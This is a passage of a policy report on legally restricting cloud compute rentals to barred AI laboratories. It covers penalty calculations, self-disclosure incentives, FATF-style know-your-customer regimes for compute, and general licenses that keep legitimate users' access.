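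## How much should compliance programs and self-reporting reduce punishment?

Officials can't suspend or fine a cloud company over a rental they don't know about, so US agencies punish companies less if they report themselves. A compute law should do the same, but halving the penalty, as agencies usually do, is not enough to persuade a company to report itself if it thinks it probably won't be caught. A good compliance program should normally reduce the penalty, but it should excuse a supplier completely only from civil penalties for honest mistakes.

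### How OFAC calculates a penalty

OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2017) list eleven general factors. They include how willful or reckless the violation was, what managers knew, how much it harmed the sanctions program, and the company's size and experience. They also include the company's compliance program, its cooperation, and what it did to fix the problem.

Some of OFAC's less obvious factors could matter a lot for compute. OFAC considers whether a violation came just after a new sanction, which would help a cloud company that needed a few days to cut off a laboratory sanctioned in the middle of a rental. It also considers whether it would probably have licensed the deal, which would help if the chips had been used only for weather forecasting.

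OFAC's director or deputy director then decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation, giving the most weight to willfulness or recklessness and to what the company knew. Renting to a laboratory with a convincing protein business as its front would not be egregious. The case of the sales manager who deleted the ownership question from the order form almost certainly would be, because OFAC specifically asks whether a company designed a process to keep itself from knowing. Leaving alerts unopened for a year might also make a case egregious, on the grounds of recklessness.

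The base penalty depends on whether the case is egregious and whether the company reported itself. If the invented rental counts as one violation, the sums under the limits that OFAC set in January 2025 are:

| | The company reported itself | OFAC found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction's value, capped at **$188,850** | A scheduled amount, capped at **$377,700** |
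| Egregious | Half the legal maximum, **$4.32 million** | The legal maximum, **$8.64 million** |

OFAC can adjust these figures. It generally reduces the penalty by 25 to 40% for a company that didn't report itself but cooperated substantially, and by up to another 25% for a first violation.

Disclosure halves the penalty, but the "egregious" label multiplies it by about 23. A careless company that avoids that label would keep about $700,000 of the $1.08 million it earned from the rental after paying the base penalty, even if it never reported anything. The $15,000 background check made sense when every violation cost $8.64 million. At the same odds, it would now save the company less than $1,000 per client, even if officials discovered every violation. The main remaining reason to pay for the check is that skipping it might look reckless.

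The guidelines are more lenient than the statute when the customer is small. If the cloud company reported an honest mistake involving the start-up's single chip, the base penalty would be $2,160, half of what the start-up paid.

The base penalty also depends on how OFAC counts violations. If OFAC treated each of the 90 daily bills as a separate violation, none would reach the cap, and the base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious rental would rise from $188,850 to $2.16 million.

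### When does it pay to confess?

Suppose the cloud company discovers after the rental that it served the laboratory, and that OFAC would call the case egregious. Reporting the violation costs $4.32 million. Not reporting it costs $8.64 million if the government finds out and nothing otherwise, so on these figures the company can expect to save money by reporting only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 50%. That threshold rises to 83% if the company expects a 40% discount for cooperating after the government finds out, but no extra discount for cooperating after reporting itself.

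If officials would discover only one hidden rental in four, confessing would cost a company less on average than staying silent only if the discount on the penalty exceeded 75%. Real companies also have other reasons to confess, including fear of prosecution and fear that their own employees will report them.

Since September 2024, BIS rules have treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS, OFAC Issue New Rules on Voluntary Self-Disclosures, Penalty Determinations, Recordkeeping*. This encourages disclosure in moderately serious cases, but it can't raise a penalty that is already at the legal maximum.

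OFAC also gives no disclosure discount if the government already knew about the violation, if the report is misleading or materially incomplete, or if a bank blocked the payment and had to report it. It doesn't count a report that an employee makes without senior management's approval. An engineer who tells OFAC about the laboratory on her own therefore gets her employer no discount, and an executive who approved the rental may be able to stop the company from disclosing the violation.

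### What a compliance program would look like at a cloud company

OFAC's *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (May 2019) isn't a legal requirement, but it describes what OFAC looks for when it judges a company's compliance program. Cleary Gottlieb's *New OFAC Guidance on Compliance Programs* (2019) lists the five parts of such a program: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. Sullivan & Cromwell's *OFAC Issues Compliance Commitments Framework* notes that OFAC also addressed the framework to foreign companies that use American goods or services, which would include a Malaysian provider with Nvidia chips.

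For a cloud company, management commitment mostly means giving someone outside the sales department the power to refuse a $4.32 million contract. That person also needs enough staff to review the alerts.

In a risk assessment, the company decides which customers to examine most closely. It should spend hours on a five-week-old client renting 1,000 chips through a reseller, but for a student renting one chip, a check against the sanctions list is enough. If the company offers encrypted machines, it will learn less from the workload, so it will have to learn more about the customer beforehand.

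The main part of a compliance program is its internal controls, which Willkie describes as procedures to identify, interdict, escalate and report forbidden activity. Before a large rental, the cloud company would find out who owns, controls and funds the customer. Its contract with a reseller would require the reseller to name its clients, apply the same checks to them and accept suspension if it refused. During the rental, the company's meters would flag any job that kept hundreds of chips busy for days, and an employee would compare the job with the customer's stated purpose. Someone on duty at night would need the authority and technical means to pause the job and save its files.

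To test a compliance program, auditors could set up a shell company and try to rent 1,000 chips through it. They could also pull fifty old alerts and count how many received a response. Training should cover compliance staff as well as sales staff, because even a large compliance department can misunderstand the rule, as Bosch's did.

### The Justice Department's new policy

OFAC and BIS can only reduce their own penalties. Companies that fear prosecution have to deal with the Justice Department, which adopted its first department-wide policy on corporate self-disclosure on March 10, 2026. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* reports that the department's National Security Division confirmed on March 30 that the policy covers its cases.

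The change is significant on paper. Under the division's 2024 policy, a company that disclosed a crime, cooperated and fixed the problem could normally expect a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors promise not to charge it as long as it keeps to certain terms. Now it can expect a declination, meaning that prosecutors close the case (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026, *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*). It must still give up its profits from the crime, and prosecutors can refuse a declination if there are aggravating circumstances, such as a very serious offense, widespread misconduct or a similar earlier case.

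A company that cooperates fully but does not receive a declination will generally get a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years and 50 to 75% off the low end of the recommended fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*. A company that never reports itself but cooperates once prosecutors investigate can still get up to 50% off.

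Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes several conditions that a compute law would have to work around:

- Telling only a regulator generally isn't enough. A cloud company that confesses to BIS should usually write to prosecutors too.
- A report isn't voluntary if the company already had a duty to make it to the department. If Congress required cloud companies to report barred customers to the Justice Department, an honest report could therefore lose the reward. The statute should say that a prompt report still counts.
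- If a whistleblower gets there first, the company can still qualify by reporting within a reasonable time, up to 120 days later. The invented rental lasts only 90.

The 120-day limit makes little sense for a training run that is still going, though it may be sensible for a company investigating four years of old invoices. If the cloud company reports on day 41, officials can stop more than half of the rental. By day 91 the rental is over, and they can only punish people for it. A compute law could give the full discount for reporting within, say, three days of discovering a live rental, and let the company finish its internal investigation afterwards.

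### Bosch confessed and Applied Materials didn't

Bosch, the German engineering company, was the first to get a declination from the National Security Division under the new policy. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of its non-U.S. subsidiaries sold Huawei more than $70 million of sensors and software without the licenses that the foreign direct product rule required. The Department of Justice's *Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), the letter closing the case, says that Bosch's compliance staff were "ill-equipped" to explain the rule. Other companies had pointed out that the rule might apply, but Bosch missed several of these chances to stop.

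Bosch reported itself before finishing its own investigation, and later added 66 people to its trade compliance staff. It agreed to give up its $11.43 million profit and pay BIS about $36.2 million. Part of one payment counted towards the other, so the total was about $39.8 million.

In April, Fagell and colleagues wondered whether the division would ever decline to prosecute an ordinary company that had profited from its violations. They found only four public resolutions in ten years under the division's earlier policies, and two of those involved organizations whose own employees had defrauded them. Bosch looks like that ordinary company. But Bosch denies that it acted willfully, and without willfulness there was no crime to prosecute, so prosecutors may have given up a case they would have lost.

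Bosch's disclosure also didn't clearly reduce its penalty. Bosch paid about 3.5 times its profit from the sales and a little over half their value. Seagate, which didn't disclose its own sales to Huawei, paid about twice its profit and 27% of the value of its sales, and it also escaped prosecution. The difference may be justified, in part because Bosch kept selling for 17 months after Seagate's settlement had made BIS's interpretation clear. But a general counsel comparing the two cases could still reasonably ask what Bosch gained by disclosing its sales.

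The Applied Materials case shows the benefit of disclosure more clearly. The company didn't report its shipments to SMIC and paid the legal maximum of about $252 million. If BIS had used OFAC's penalty table, a timely self-report would have halved the starting penalty to about $126 million, before any credit for cooperation.

Long (2026), in *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?*, compares the penalties for Applied Materials and Seagate, which did not report themselves, with those for two companies that did. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, paid $500,000, and Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, paid $1 million. These penalties were far smaller, but Long warns that the conduct also differed. A company that has made an innocent mistake has less to fear from reporting it, so companies that self-report will tend to have milder cases whatever the discount is.

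### Does leniency bring violations to light?

Export control provides little evidence. In June 2022, BIS began resolving most minor disclosures within 60 days. *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*, WTTL's article on the update BIS issued in April 2023, reports no material change in the number of disclosures BIS had received. That was a short period, and faster handling of minor cases gave no one a new reason to disclose serious ones. According to JD Supra, the Justice Department hadn't published specific figures on how many of its investigations began with a disclosure.

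The record on price-fixing is more encouraging. The Justice Department runs a separate leniency program for cartels, which it strengthened in 1993. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Nathan Miller, 2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose around that time and later fell below its old level. We would expect this if leniency first exposes cartels and then discourages companies from forming them.

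Cartel leniency gives full protection only to the first member to confess, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The sanctions and export policies lack this feature. A compute law could create the same race, because a hidden rental usually involves a cloud company, a reseller and perhaps a broker or a lender. If only the first to report escaped prosecution, the reseller who set up the shell company would have reason to fear that anyone he had told about it would report first. He probably shouldn't be eligible for leniency, or he could organize the scheme, collect his money and then turn in his customers.

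Leniency stops encouraging companies to report themselves if they doubt that they will get it. Troutman Pepper Locke points to Exyte, which BIS fined even though it had reported itself, and thinks that companies may prefer to fix problems quietly if BIS becomes harsher with those that confess. This is a problem for compute because officials will be most reluctant to be lenient in the cases they most want companies to report.

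### Who benefits from leniency

Critics can fairly say that predictable discounts let a company treat violations as a cost of doing business, but whether this is true depends on whether the company keeps the profit from the violation. The Justice Department takes all of that profit, even when it declines to prosecute. OFAC's table doesn't, at least in non-egregious cases, which is why the careless cloud company could come out $700,000 ahead. Requiring every supplier that gets a discount to hand over this profit would fix the problem without discouraging many confessions, since a company that confesses early has earned less.

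Large companies can also earn the discounts more easily. If each of Bosch's 66 new employees costs $150,000 a year, they cost $9.9 million in total, more than twice the price of the rental. A three-person reseller can't afford anything close to that. OFAC takes a company's size into account, and a compute law could go further by specifying the few checks small suppliers must make.

The complaint about managers is harder to answer, because shareholders pay the fine while the manager who approved the deal may have left with a bonus. The Department of Justice argues that leniency towards companies helps it pursue the individuals responsible, because a company must hand over what it knows about them. Bosch's letter expressly does not protect any individual. The department announced no charges against anyone at Bosch with the letter, but that may mean nobody there had acted willfully. The department's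 argument would be more convincing if it published how many managers it had charged after companies turned them in.

### A defense or a discount?

Under OFAC's guidelines, even an excellent compliance program only reduces the penalty. Under British bribery law, a company is liable when someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, but it has a complete defense if it can prove it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

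A complete defense would give companies certainty. A cloud company that paid for ownership checks would know it was protected, so it would have less reason to turn away every unfamiliar start-up. But a defense also encourages companies to do only what the defense requires, and laboratories would soon learn how to pass the checks. It could also protect a company whose program existed mainly on paper. The sales manager's firm had screening software that worked, but he ignored it.

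For the crime, a compliance program should reduce the company's punishment but not eliminate it. If an employee knowingly served the laboratory to make money for the company, the company shouldn't keep the proceeds just because it trained its employees well. The reduction could still be very large where insiders deceived the company's own compliance team, as prosecutors allege happened at Super Micro.

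A complete defense makes more sense against a civil penalty that requires no fault. If a cloud company checked the sanctions list, asked who owned the client, got a plausible answer with documents, and stopped service when it learned the answer was false, it did about all anyone could ask. Fining it would mostly lead other companies to avoid new customers. The defense should fail if the company left any warning sign unresolved, even one not on an official checklist.

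The company should also have to prove with records that it ran its checks. OFAC's maximum penalty for failing to keep them is $73,011, so a company facing an $8.64 million penalty might be better off with no logs. Under a compute law, a supplier that can't produce its logs should lose both the defense and the discount.

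## Could every country be made to require identity checks on compute customers?

If supplying compute is a crime only when done knowingly, a cloud company has a reason not to ask who its customers are, so the law must also require it to ask. But if only some countries require this, a laboratory can rent compute in one that doesn't. Governments faced the same problem with banks. Without a treaty, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has persuaded nearly all of them to promise to require customer checks. A similar body could probably get most countries to pass know-your-customer (KYC) laws for compute within several years. Getting them to enforce those laws would be much harder, and the body would have the least influence over the United States and China.

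### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim adapted their know-your-customer (KYC) scheme from banking. It would apply only to customers whose total compute use reached a threshold. They suggested initially setting this at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. A provider would keep a running total of each customer's use, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks.

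To pass the check, a customer would supply its incorporation papers and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, meaning the people who own at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control. The control test would cover the laboratory behind the shell company even if the laboratory held no shares. The customer would also outline what the compute was for and identify anyone it would sublet it to. The provider would check these answers against government registries and keep records of everyone it served or refused.

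Providers would then report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs such as unclear funding, logins from a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than the leading models need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and review the threshold as training became more efficient. The government could also order a provider to pause a customer's service.

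The threshold is the weak part. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. The hypothetical rental would supply about 15% of that, which is too little to reach even the 50% warning. The laboratory could complete a run the size of GPT-4's by renting the same amount from each of seven companies. Egan and Heim foresaw such splitting and wanted providers to compare customer lists, perhaps with cryptography that reveals only the names they have in common. That would fail if the laboratory used a different shell company for each rental, and US antitrust law may also restrict what competitors can share.

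The suggested two-tier system is more promising. All cloud customers would get a light identity check, and only the largest would get the full investigation. For barred projects, a middle tier starting at a few hundred chips would also make sense, because the hypothetical rental falls in that range.

Egan and Heim's history of bank reporting shows why penalties matter. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

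### What governments have done since

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. The companies would have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, and to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an order on foreign hackers that President Trump signed in January 2021. The reports on AI training came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. Because the checks applied to foreign customers, the rule would have been little use against a California laboratory with American owners even if it had been finalized.

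The US has since used chip licenses to impose know-your-customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on chip sales to China, requires the buyer to have procedures that keep out military users, weapons programs and companies on the Entity List. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass on models trained on them to users the license application did not disclose, unless the bureau agrees.

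The rule is much stricter about the chips than about the customers. An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. No independent auditor has to test the know-your-customer procedures, although the bureau says it will routinely check the exporter's certifications. The November 2026 rule on remote access extends customer checks to data centers elsewhere.

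India has a much broader rule. Since 2022 it has required data centers and cloud companies to record each customer's validated name and address, ownership, and purpose in hiring the service, and to keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The rule also covers VPN companies, which help people hide their location online, and several of them removed their servers from the country in response. Cloud companies can't move their data centers as easily, but their customers can switch to renting from another country within hours.

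China has required real-name registration for many online services since 2017. The EU's AI Act regulates the people who develop and deploy AI systems but doesn't require cloud companies to identify their customers. A laboratory therefore faces very different identity checks depending on where it rents compute.

### How FATF works without a treaty

The G7 countries set up FATF in 1989. It issues 40 recommendations, which have no legal force until a country writes them into its own law. FATF and its regional partner bodies now cover 205 countries and territories. Some of its standards have a fairly obvious compute equivalent:

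| FATF standard | What it requires for money | A compute version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 7 | Countries freeze the assets of people and groups that the UN Security Council lists over weapons proliferation | Countries make suppliers stop serving projects on an international list |
| Recommendation 10 | Banks identify customers and their beneficial owners, learn the purpose of the account and keep watching it | Suppliers do the same for large rentals |
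| Recommendation 24 | Authorities can find out who owns and controls companies | Cloud companies can look this up too |
| The "travel rule" | Crypto firms pass on the names of the sender and recipient with each transfer | Resellers pass their clients' names to the company running the chips |

The compute travel rule would help most in the invented rental, where an ordinary KYC check might stop at the reseller.

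*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how FATF's members evaluate one another. A team of about five experts, including specialists in law, finance and policing, usually visits the country for ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, all the members meet to debate the team's report and make the final decision on it. They rate the country's laws and, separately, how well those laws work in practice. FATF put more weight on results in a new round of evaluations that began with Belgium and Malaysia (FATF, 2025).

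FATF can place countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to a plan to fix their problems by set deadlines. The "black list" is for countries that FATF considers high-risk, currently Iran, North Korea and Burma. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only to apply extra checks to dealings with Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

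The grey list works, even though it forbids nothing itself, because many banks feed FATF's lists into software that rates each country's risk. When a new list comes out, the software may require more paperwork for payments to a listed country, and some banks decide that customers there are no longer worth the extra work. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is a main reason that a listing still affects payments even when everyone expected it.

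### Monaco's 28 months on the list

European evaluators criticized Monaco's controls in a January 2023 report. FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024. Monaco's action plan included asking other countries to seize more criminal assets and punishing firms that broke the ownership rules.

In June 2026 FATF gave Monaco's reforms preliminary approval, but inspectors still had to visit and confirm them (Tanti (2026), in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). Monaco was still on the grey list in mid-October (NEWS.MC (2026), in *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*) and came off on October 30 (Brodie (2026), in *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*). FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo at the same time but warned Vietnam that its reforms were too slow (Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes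 Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

The process took nearly four years from the critical report to the removal, even though Monaco cooperated. A compute list that moved at this pace could improve a country's laws, but it would be too slow to stop a particular 90-day rental.

### Does listing a country cost it anything?

The best-known estimate of how grey-listing affects capital inflows comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on mostly emerging and developing countries. Their main estimates covered 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. To separate the effect of listing from other influences on investment, they used a statistical method called lasso to choose control variables from 2,842 candidates. They found that inflows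 of foreign capital fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP around a listing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%.

That figure depends on how long a period counts as "around" the listing. It was 7.6% with three quarters on either side and 4.8% with only one. Listings made up just 0.7% of the observations. Earlier studies mostly found small effects or none, although one found that a listed country received 7 to 10% fewer payments from abroad.

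Lagarda and Verastegui used newer data on 86 countries and estimated that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70% of the loss, perhaps because banks that have closed their accounts there are slow to reopen them.

Even the lower estimates are large compared with the profits from renting compute. For an economy of $400 billion a year, roughly Malaysia's size, they come to between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion a quarter. A finance minister expecting that loss would have good reason to force every data center in the country to check its customers. But these studies measure the cost of a listing, and Lagarda and Verastegui say their results don't show whether a listing reduces money laundering.

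### How crypto firms came under the rules

Cryptocurrency is probably the closest precedent for compute, because in October 2018 FATF extended its standards to an industry that had grown up without them. By April 2026, according to FATF (2026), evaluators had rated 149 countries and territories on the new rules. One was fully compliant, 51 were largely compliant, 64 were partially compliant and 33 were not compliant. The share in the top two grades had risen from 24% in 2022 to 35%, but evaluators had rated only 54 places by 2022, so the two percentages cover different groups.

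Countries have been much quicker to pass rules than to apply them. In FATF's 2026 survey, 83% of the governments that answered the question had passed a travel rule, but almost half of those had never acted to enforce it. Of 145 governments, 124 reported assessing the risks of crypto. Evaluators were satisfied with only 48 of the 149 places they rated, although they also looked at whether the government had acted on its assessment.

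A complete ban doesn't easily bring a country into compliance either. Of the 33 countries that prohibit some or all crypto business, evaluators rated only six largely compliant. A country that banned large training runs but didn't look for violations would also fall short.

These figures are consistent with criticism of FATF. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance, where they pass the laws FATF wants and bear the costs without becoming much safer. Other research they review links listing to lower foreign aid and lost relationships with foreign banks. Those losses also hurt people who haven't laundered money, such as a family waiting for money from a relative abroad.

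The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms spent $274.1 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022. Compute KYC could be far cheaper because it would cover few customers. If suppliers worldwide spent $15,000 investigating each of 5,000 large rentals a year, the total would be $75 million, less than a thousandth of what financial firms spent. Most of those customers would already have documents showing who owns them, since their banks ask for the same documents.

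### Who would report, and what?

In the compute version, every company that sells compute directly to a large customer should have a duty to check and report. In the invented rental, that means both the cloud company and the reseller. Egan and Heim focused on cloud companies but left open the possibility of including hardware sellers. A law on barred projects would need to include them, because a laboratory that buys its own chips has no cloud company to report it. The seller should report bulk orders, and a data-center operator should report a tenant whose power use suggests thousands of chips.

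Banks report suspicious transactions to a national financial intelligence unit, and FATF's standards forbid them to warn the customer. A compute unit would need a different idea of what is suspicious. Useful signs might include:

- A client that said it would run a chatbot keeps all its chips working on one linked job for weeks.
- A new client uploads a file of several terabytes and is running at full load within hours, which suggests that it is continuing a training run from somewhere else.
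- A rental ends just below the reporting threshold, and a similar one begins under another name.

None of these proves that the project is barred. They are useful mainly because one office could compare reports from several suppliers. If a laboratory split its training run among them, for example, the office might notice four clients that started one after another with files of the same size. If the suppliers were in different countries, the offices there would have to share reports, as 166 financial intelligence units already do through a network called the Egmont Group.

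Compute has far fewer important suppliers than banking. Egan and Heim named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples of providers with enough computing power to matter. They also cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, only a minority of which held AI chips. Companies have built many more since, but the number of countries with enough chips for a very large training run is still much smaller than 205. A compute body could start with those countries and add others as they built data centers. But within each country it should cover small providers too, or the laboratory would rent from one of them.

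A compute list would also pressure countries differently. When FATF lists a country, banks can make payments to it harder almost immediately. The natural penalty in compute is to restrict sales of new chips, which Egan and Heim suggest doing if diplomacy fails, but a country that already had all the chips it needed might ignore that threat. It would have more to lose if FATF made compute checks part of its standards, because failing them could then put its bank payments at risk too.

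### Who would evaluate the United States and China?

FATF has had little success in getting the United States to fix its weaknesses. Egan and Heim expected a new federal registry of company owners, due to open in January 2024, to help expose shell companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a Delaware shell company doesn't have to report its owners to the registry. FATF's evaluators visited in March 2026, according to FATF (2026), and their report rated the country "low" on ownership transparency, the worst of four grades and the same one it received in 2016. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, writes that the United States must now undergo enhanced follow-up, which means reporting back to FATF more often. He also describes a separate request that would let the government dispose of ownership reports that companies have already filed.

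Monaco spent 28 months on the grey list, while the United States has so far only had to do more paperwork. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the ratings cover many subjects and the United States has done well on others. But the rich countries that founded FATF designed the system, and banks everywhere need access to dollars, so few governments would want to list the United States. FATF's members also decide by consensus, so the United States or China would probably need only a few allies to block its own listing.

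This would be a bigger problem for compute than for money, because the United States and China have most of the world's AI chips and the laboratories most likely to use them. A compute body that could discipline only countries such as Malaysia and Monaco would miss most of the risk. The United States and China would have to agree to inspect each other or let a third party do it. Third-party inspection has some precedent, since an IMF-led team evaluated China for FATF in 2018.

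Both governments would resist letting foreigners read their cloud companies' customer files. Evaluators could still learn a lot by posing as customers. They could use a shell company to request 1,000 chips from twenty providers in each country, then count how many asked who owned the shell company. In a similar test for *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used false names to email thousands of firms that set up shell companies. Firms in rich countries were less likely to ask for proper identification than firms in tax havens.

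## How can legitimate users keep access to compute?

A supplier that refuses every unfamiliar customer breaks no law, but it can stop a hospital's research along with a barred project. Evaluators could pose as customers to learn how many honest start-ups cloud companies turn away. The best remedy is probably a general license, a published permission that suppliers can use without applying. Its limits should be based on usage that suppliers can measure themselves, because the same chips serve permitted and forbidden work and customers can lie about which they are doing.

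### Why suppliers refuse lawful customers

A supplier that refuses a lawful customer loses only the profit from that sale. If the cloud company turns away a research group that wanted to rent one chip for 90 days, it gives up $1,080, while the group may lose its whole project.

Unclear rules make it more tempting to refuse customers. In May 2026, BIS told "bona fide" data-center operators that they could keep using their chips, but as Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, it didn't define "bona fide" or say when it would. The AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force at the time, although BIS had promised not to enforce it. Pillsbury noted that this left companies to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule.

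The best evidence on refusals comes from banking. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017) reports a survey of American charities that work abroad, two-thirds of which had trouble with their banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37%, while about 6% had lost an account. The survey doesn't show how much of this trouble came from banks' fear of penalties rather than other motives, such as the low profits on a small charity's account. But many of the charities had resorted to carrying cash, which is harder to trace than a bank transfer. Cloud customers who are refused service could likewise turn to companies that are less careful about whom they serve.

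In December 2011, Sunrise Community Banks in Minnesota stopped handling money transfers to Somalia. Two months earlier, a jury had convicted two local women of sending money to al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group that the United States had designated a terrorist organization in 2008. Nobody had accused Sunrise of a crime, and most senders were supporting relatives in Somalia during a famine.

### The Somalia famine

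The United Nations declared a famine in two regions of southern Somalia in July 2011. Al-Shabaab controlled much of the south, so aid groups often couldn't deliver food without paying its fees or hiring trucks from people connected to it. Under section 2339B, knowingly making such payments could be a crime, whatever the purpose.

The 1994 version of section 2339A exempted humanitarian assistance to people uninvolved in the crimes. In 1996 Congress replaced that exception with the present one for medicine and religious materials, as the notes in the U.S. Code show, so food, tents and clean water are no longer exempt.

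US humanitarian aid to Somalia fell by 88% between 2008 and 2010, according to Pantuliano and colleagues (2011) in *Counter-terrorism and Humanitarian Action*. About two weeks after the UN declared a famine in Somalia, American officials announced a sanctions license for groups that the US government funded. They also said food reaching al-Shabaab by accident would not be an enforcement priority. The license didn't cover charities that relied on private donations, and it didn't change section 2339B. A later study for the UN's food agency and a US famine-warning network estimated that about 258,000 people died between October 2010 and April 2012, half of them children under five.

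Nobody can say how many of those deaths the law caused. Drought and high food prices contributed, and al-Shabaab itself drove out aid agencies. The World Food Programme had suspended its work in the south in January 2010 because of attacks and demands for money.

The government replies that diverted aid strengthens armed groups, which can eat or sell the food or tax the people delivering it. UN monitors reported in March 2010 that contractors, militants and local UN staff were diverting up to half of Somalia's food aid, although the World Food Programme disputed this. The Supreme Court accepted a broader version of the argument in *Humanitarian Law Project*, but the Charity & Security Network notes that a humanitarian exemption was not at issue there and that Congress could still write one.

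The government's reply is serious, but it is a better argument for controls on delivery than for a total ban. Those controls would be easier for compute, because a cloud company that discovers a diversion can switch off the chips, while a donor can't take back grain once the truck has left the warehouse.

### Exemptions written into the statute

A statutory exemption protects a supplier even if officials dislike the customer, but courts may read it narrowly. Rafiq Sabir, a Florida doctor, promised an undercover agent that he would treat wounded al-Qaeda fighters. In *United States v. Farhane* (2011), the Second Circuit upheld his conviction, reasoning that the material-support law's exemption for "medicine" covers the medicine itself and not a doctor's services. An exemption for medicine in a compute law would therefore probably not cover the servers a company uses to design a drug.

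IEEPA's exemptions are broader. One covers donations of food, clothing and medicine to relieve suffering, but the president can override it by finding that such donations would seriously impair the response to the emergency. President Obama did so for al-Shabaab and other listed parties in Somalia in April 2010, 15 months before the UN declared a famine there.

Another exemption covers information and informational materials, such as books and films, in any format. It has already protected a form of computing. In 2020 the Commerce Department used IEEPA to bar American companies from hosting TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, but two federal judges blocked the restrictions, relying largely on this exemption.

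The TikTok rulings probably wouldn't protect a training run. OFAC's Iran rules, for example, exempt only information that is "fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal, and a model still in training doesn't meet that test. A finished model is a harder case because its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are arguably information. If Congress copied the exemption unchanged into a compute law, a barred laboratory could argue that cloud companies were allowed to host the model it had just finished.

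### General License D-2, clause by clause

A general license can be much more specific than a statute. OFAC issued *General License D-2* on September 23, 2022, during mass protests in Iran, to help ordinary Iranians communicate despite their government's censorship. It replaced a license that had gone more than eight years without an update, according to Gibson Dunn (2022).

| Clause | What D-2 says | A compute version |
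|---|---|---|
| Services | Permits paid or free services for communicating online, and cloud services that support them | Permit listed uses, such as running a public chatbot |
| Software | Permits software that makes those services possible | Permit the tools needed for those uses |
| Devices | Permits items on an attached list, such as phones and laptops | List chips too weak for large training runs |
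| Connections | Permits consumer internet service | Permit small accounts |
| Returning goods | Lets people bring certain devices and software back to the United States | Let suppliers recover their servers |
| Government users | Permits some free, public services but excludes most others | Keep public websites open to a barred laboratory, but not rented chips |
| Exclusions | Excludes business-grade connections and some web hosting for businesses | Exclude large linked groups of chips |
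| Other requests | Offers case-by-case licenses for further work on internet freedom | Offer them for larger research projects |

D-2 also removed the earlier license's requirement that communications be "personal," according to Thompson Hine's *OFAC Issues Updated Iran General License* (2022). A provider couldn't have verified that requirement without reading its customers' messages. A compute license that depended on what a customer was running on encrypted machines would have the same problem.

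The cloud clause covers only cloud services that support online communication or other dealings that the Iran rules already allow. OFAC's guidance on a similar Cuban license, *OFAC Cuba FAQ 785* (2024), counts virtual machines as cloud services, so a rented computer can qualify if the customer uses it for something permitted. An Iranian biologist could probably rent one to run a video conference, but she would need some other permission to train a protein model on it.

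OFAC's guidance treats some paid office software as permitted, according to HSF Kramer's *OFAC Releases New Iran Internet Guidance* (2023), but payroll software generally does not qualify (OFAC, 2024). Small suppliers may struggle with such distinctions.

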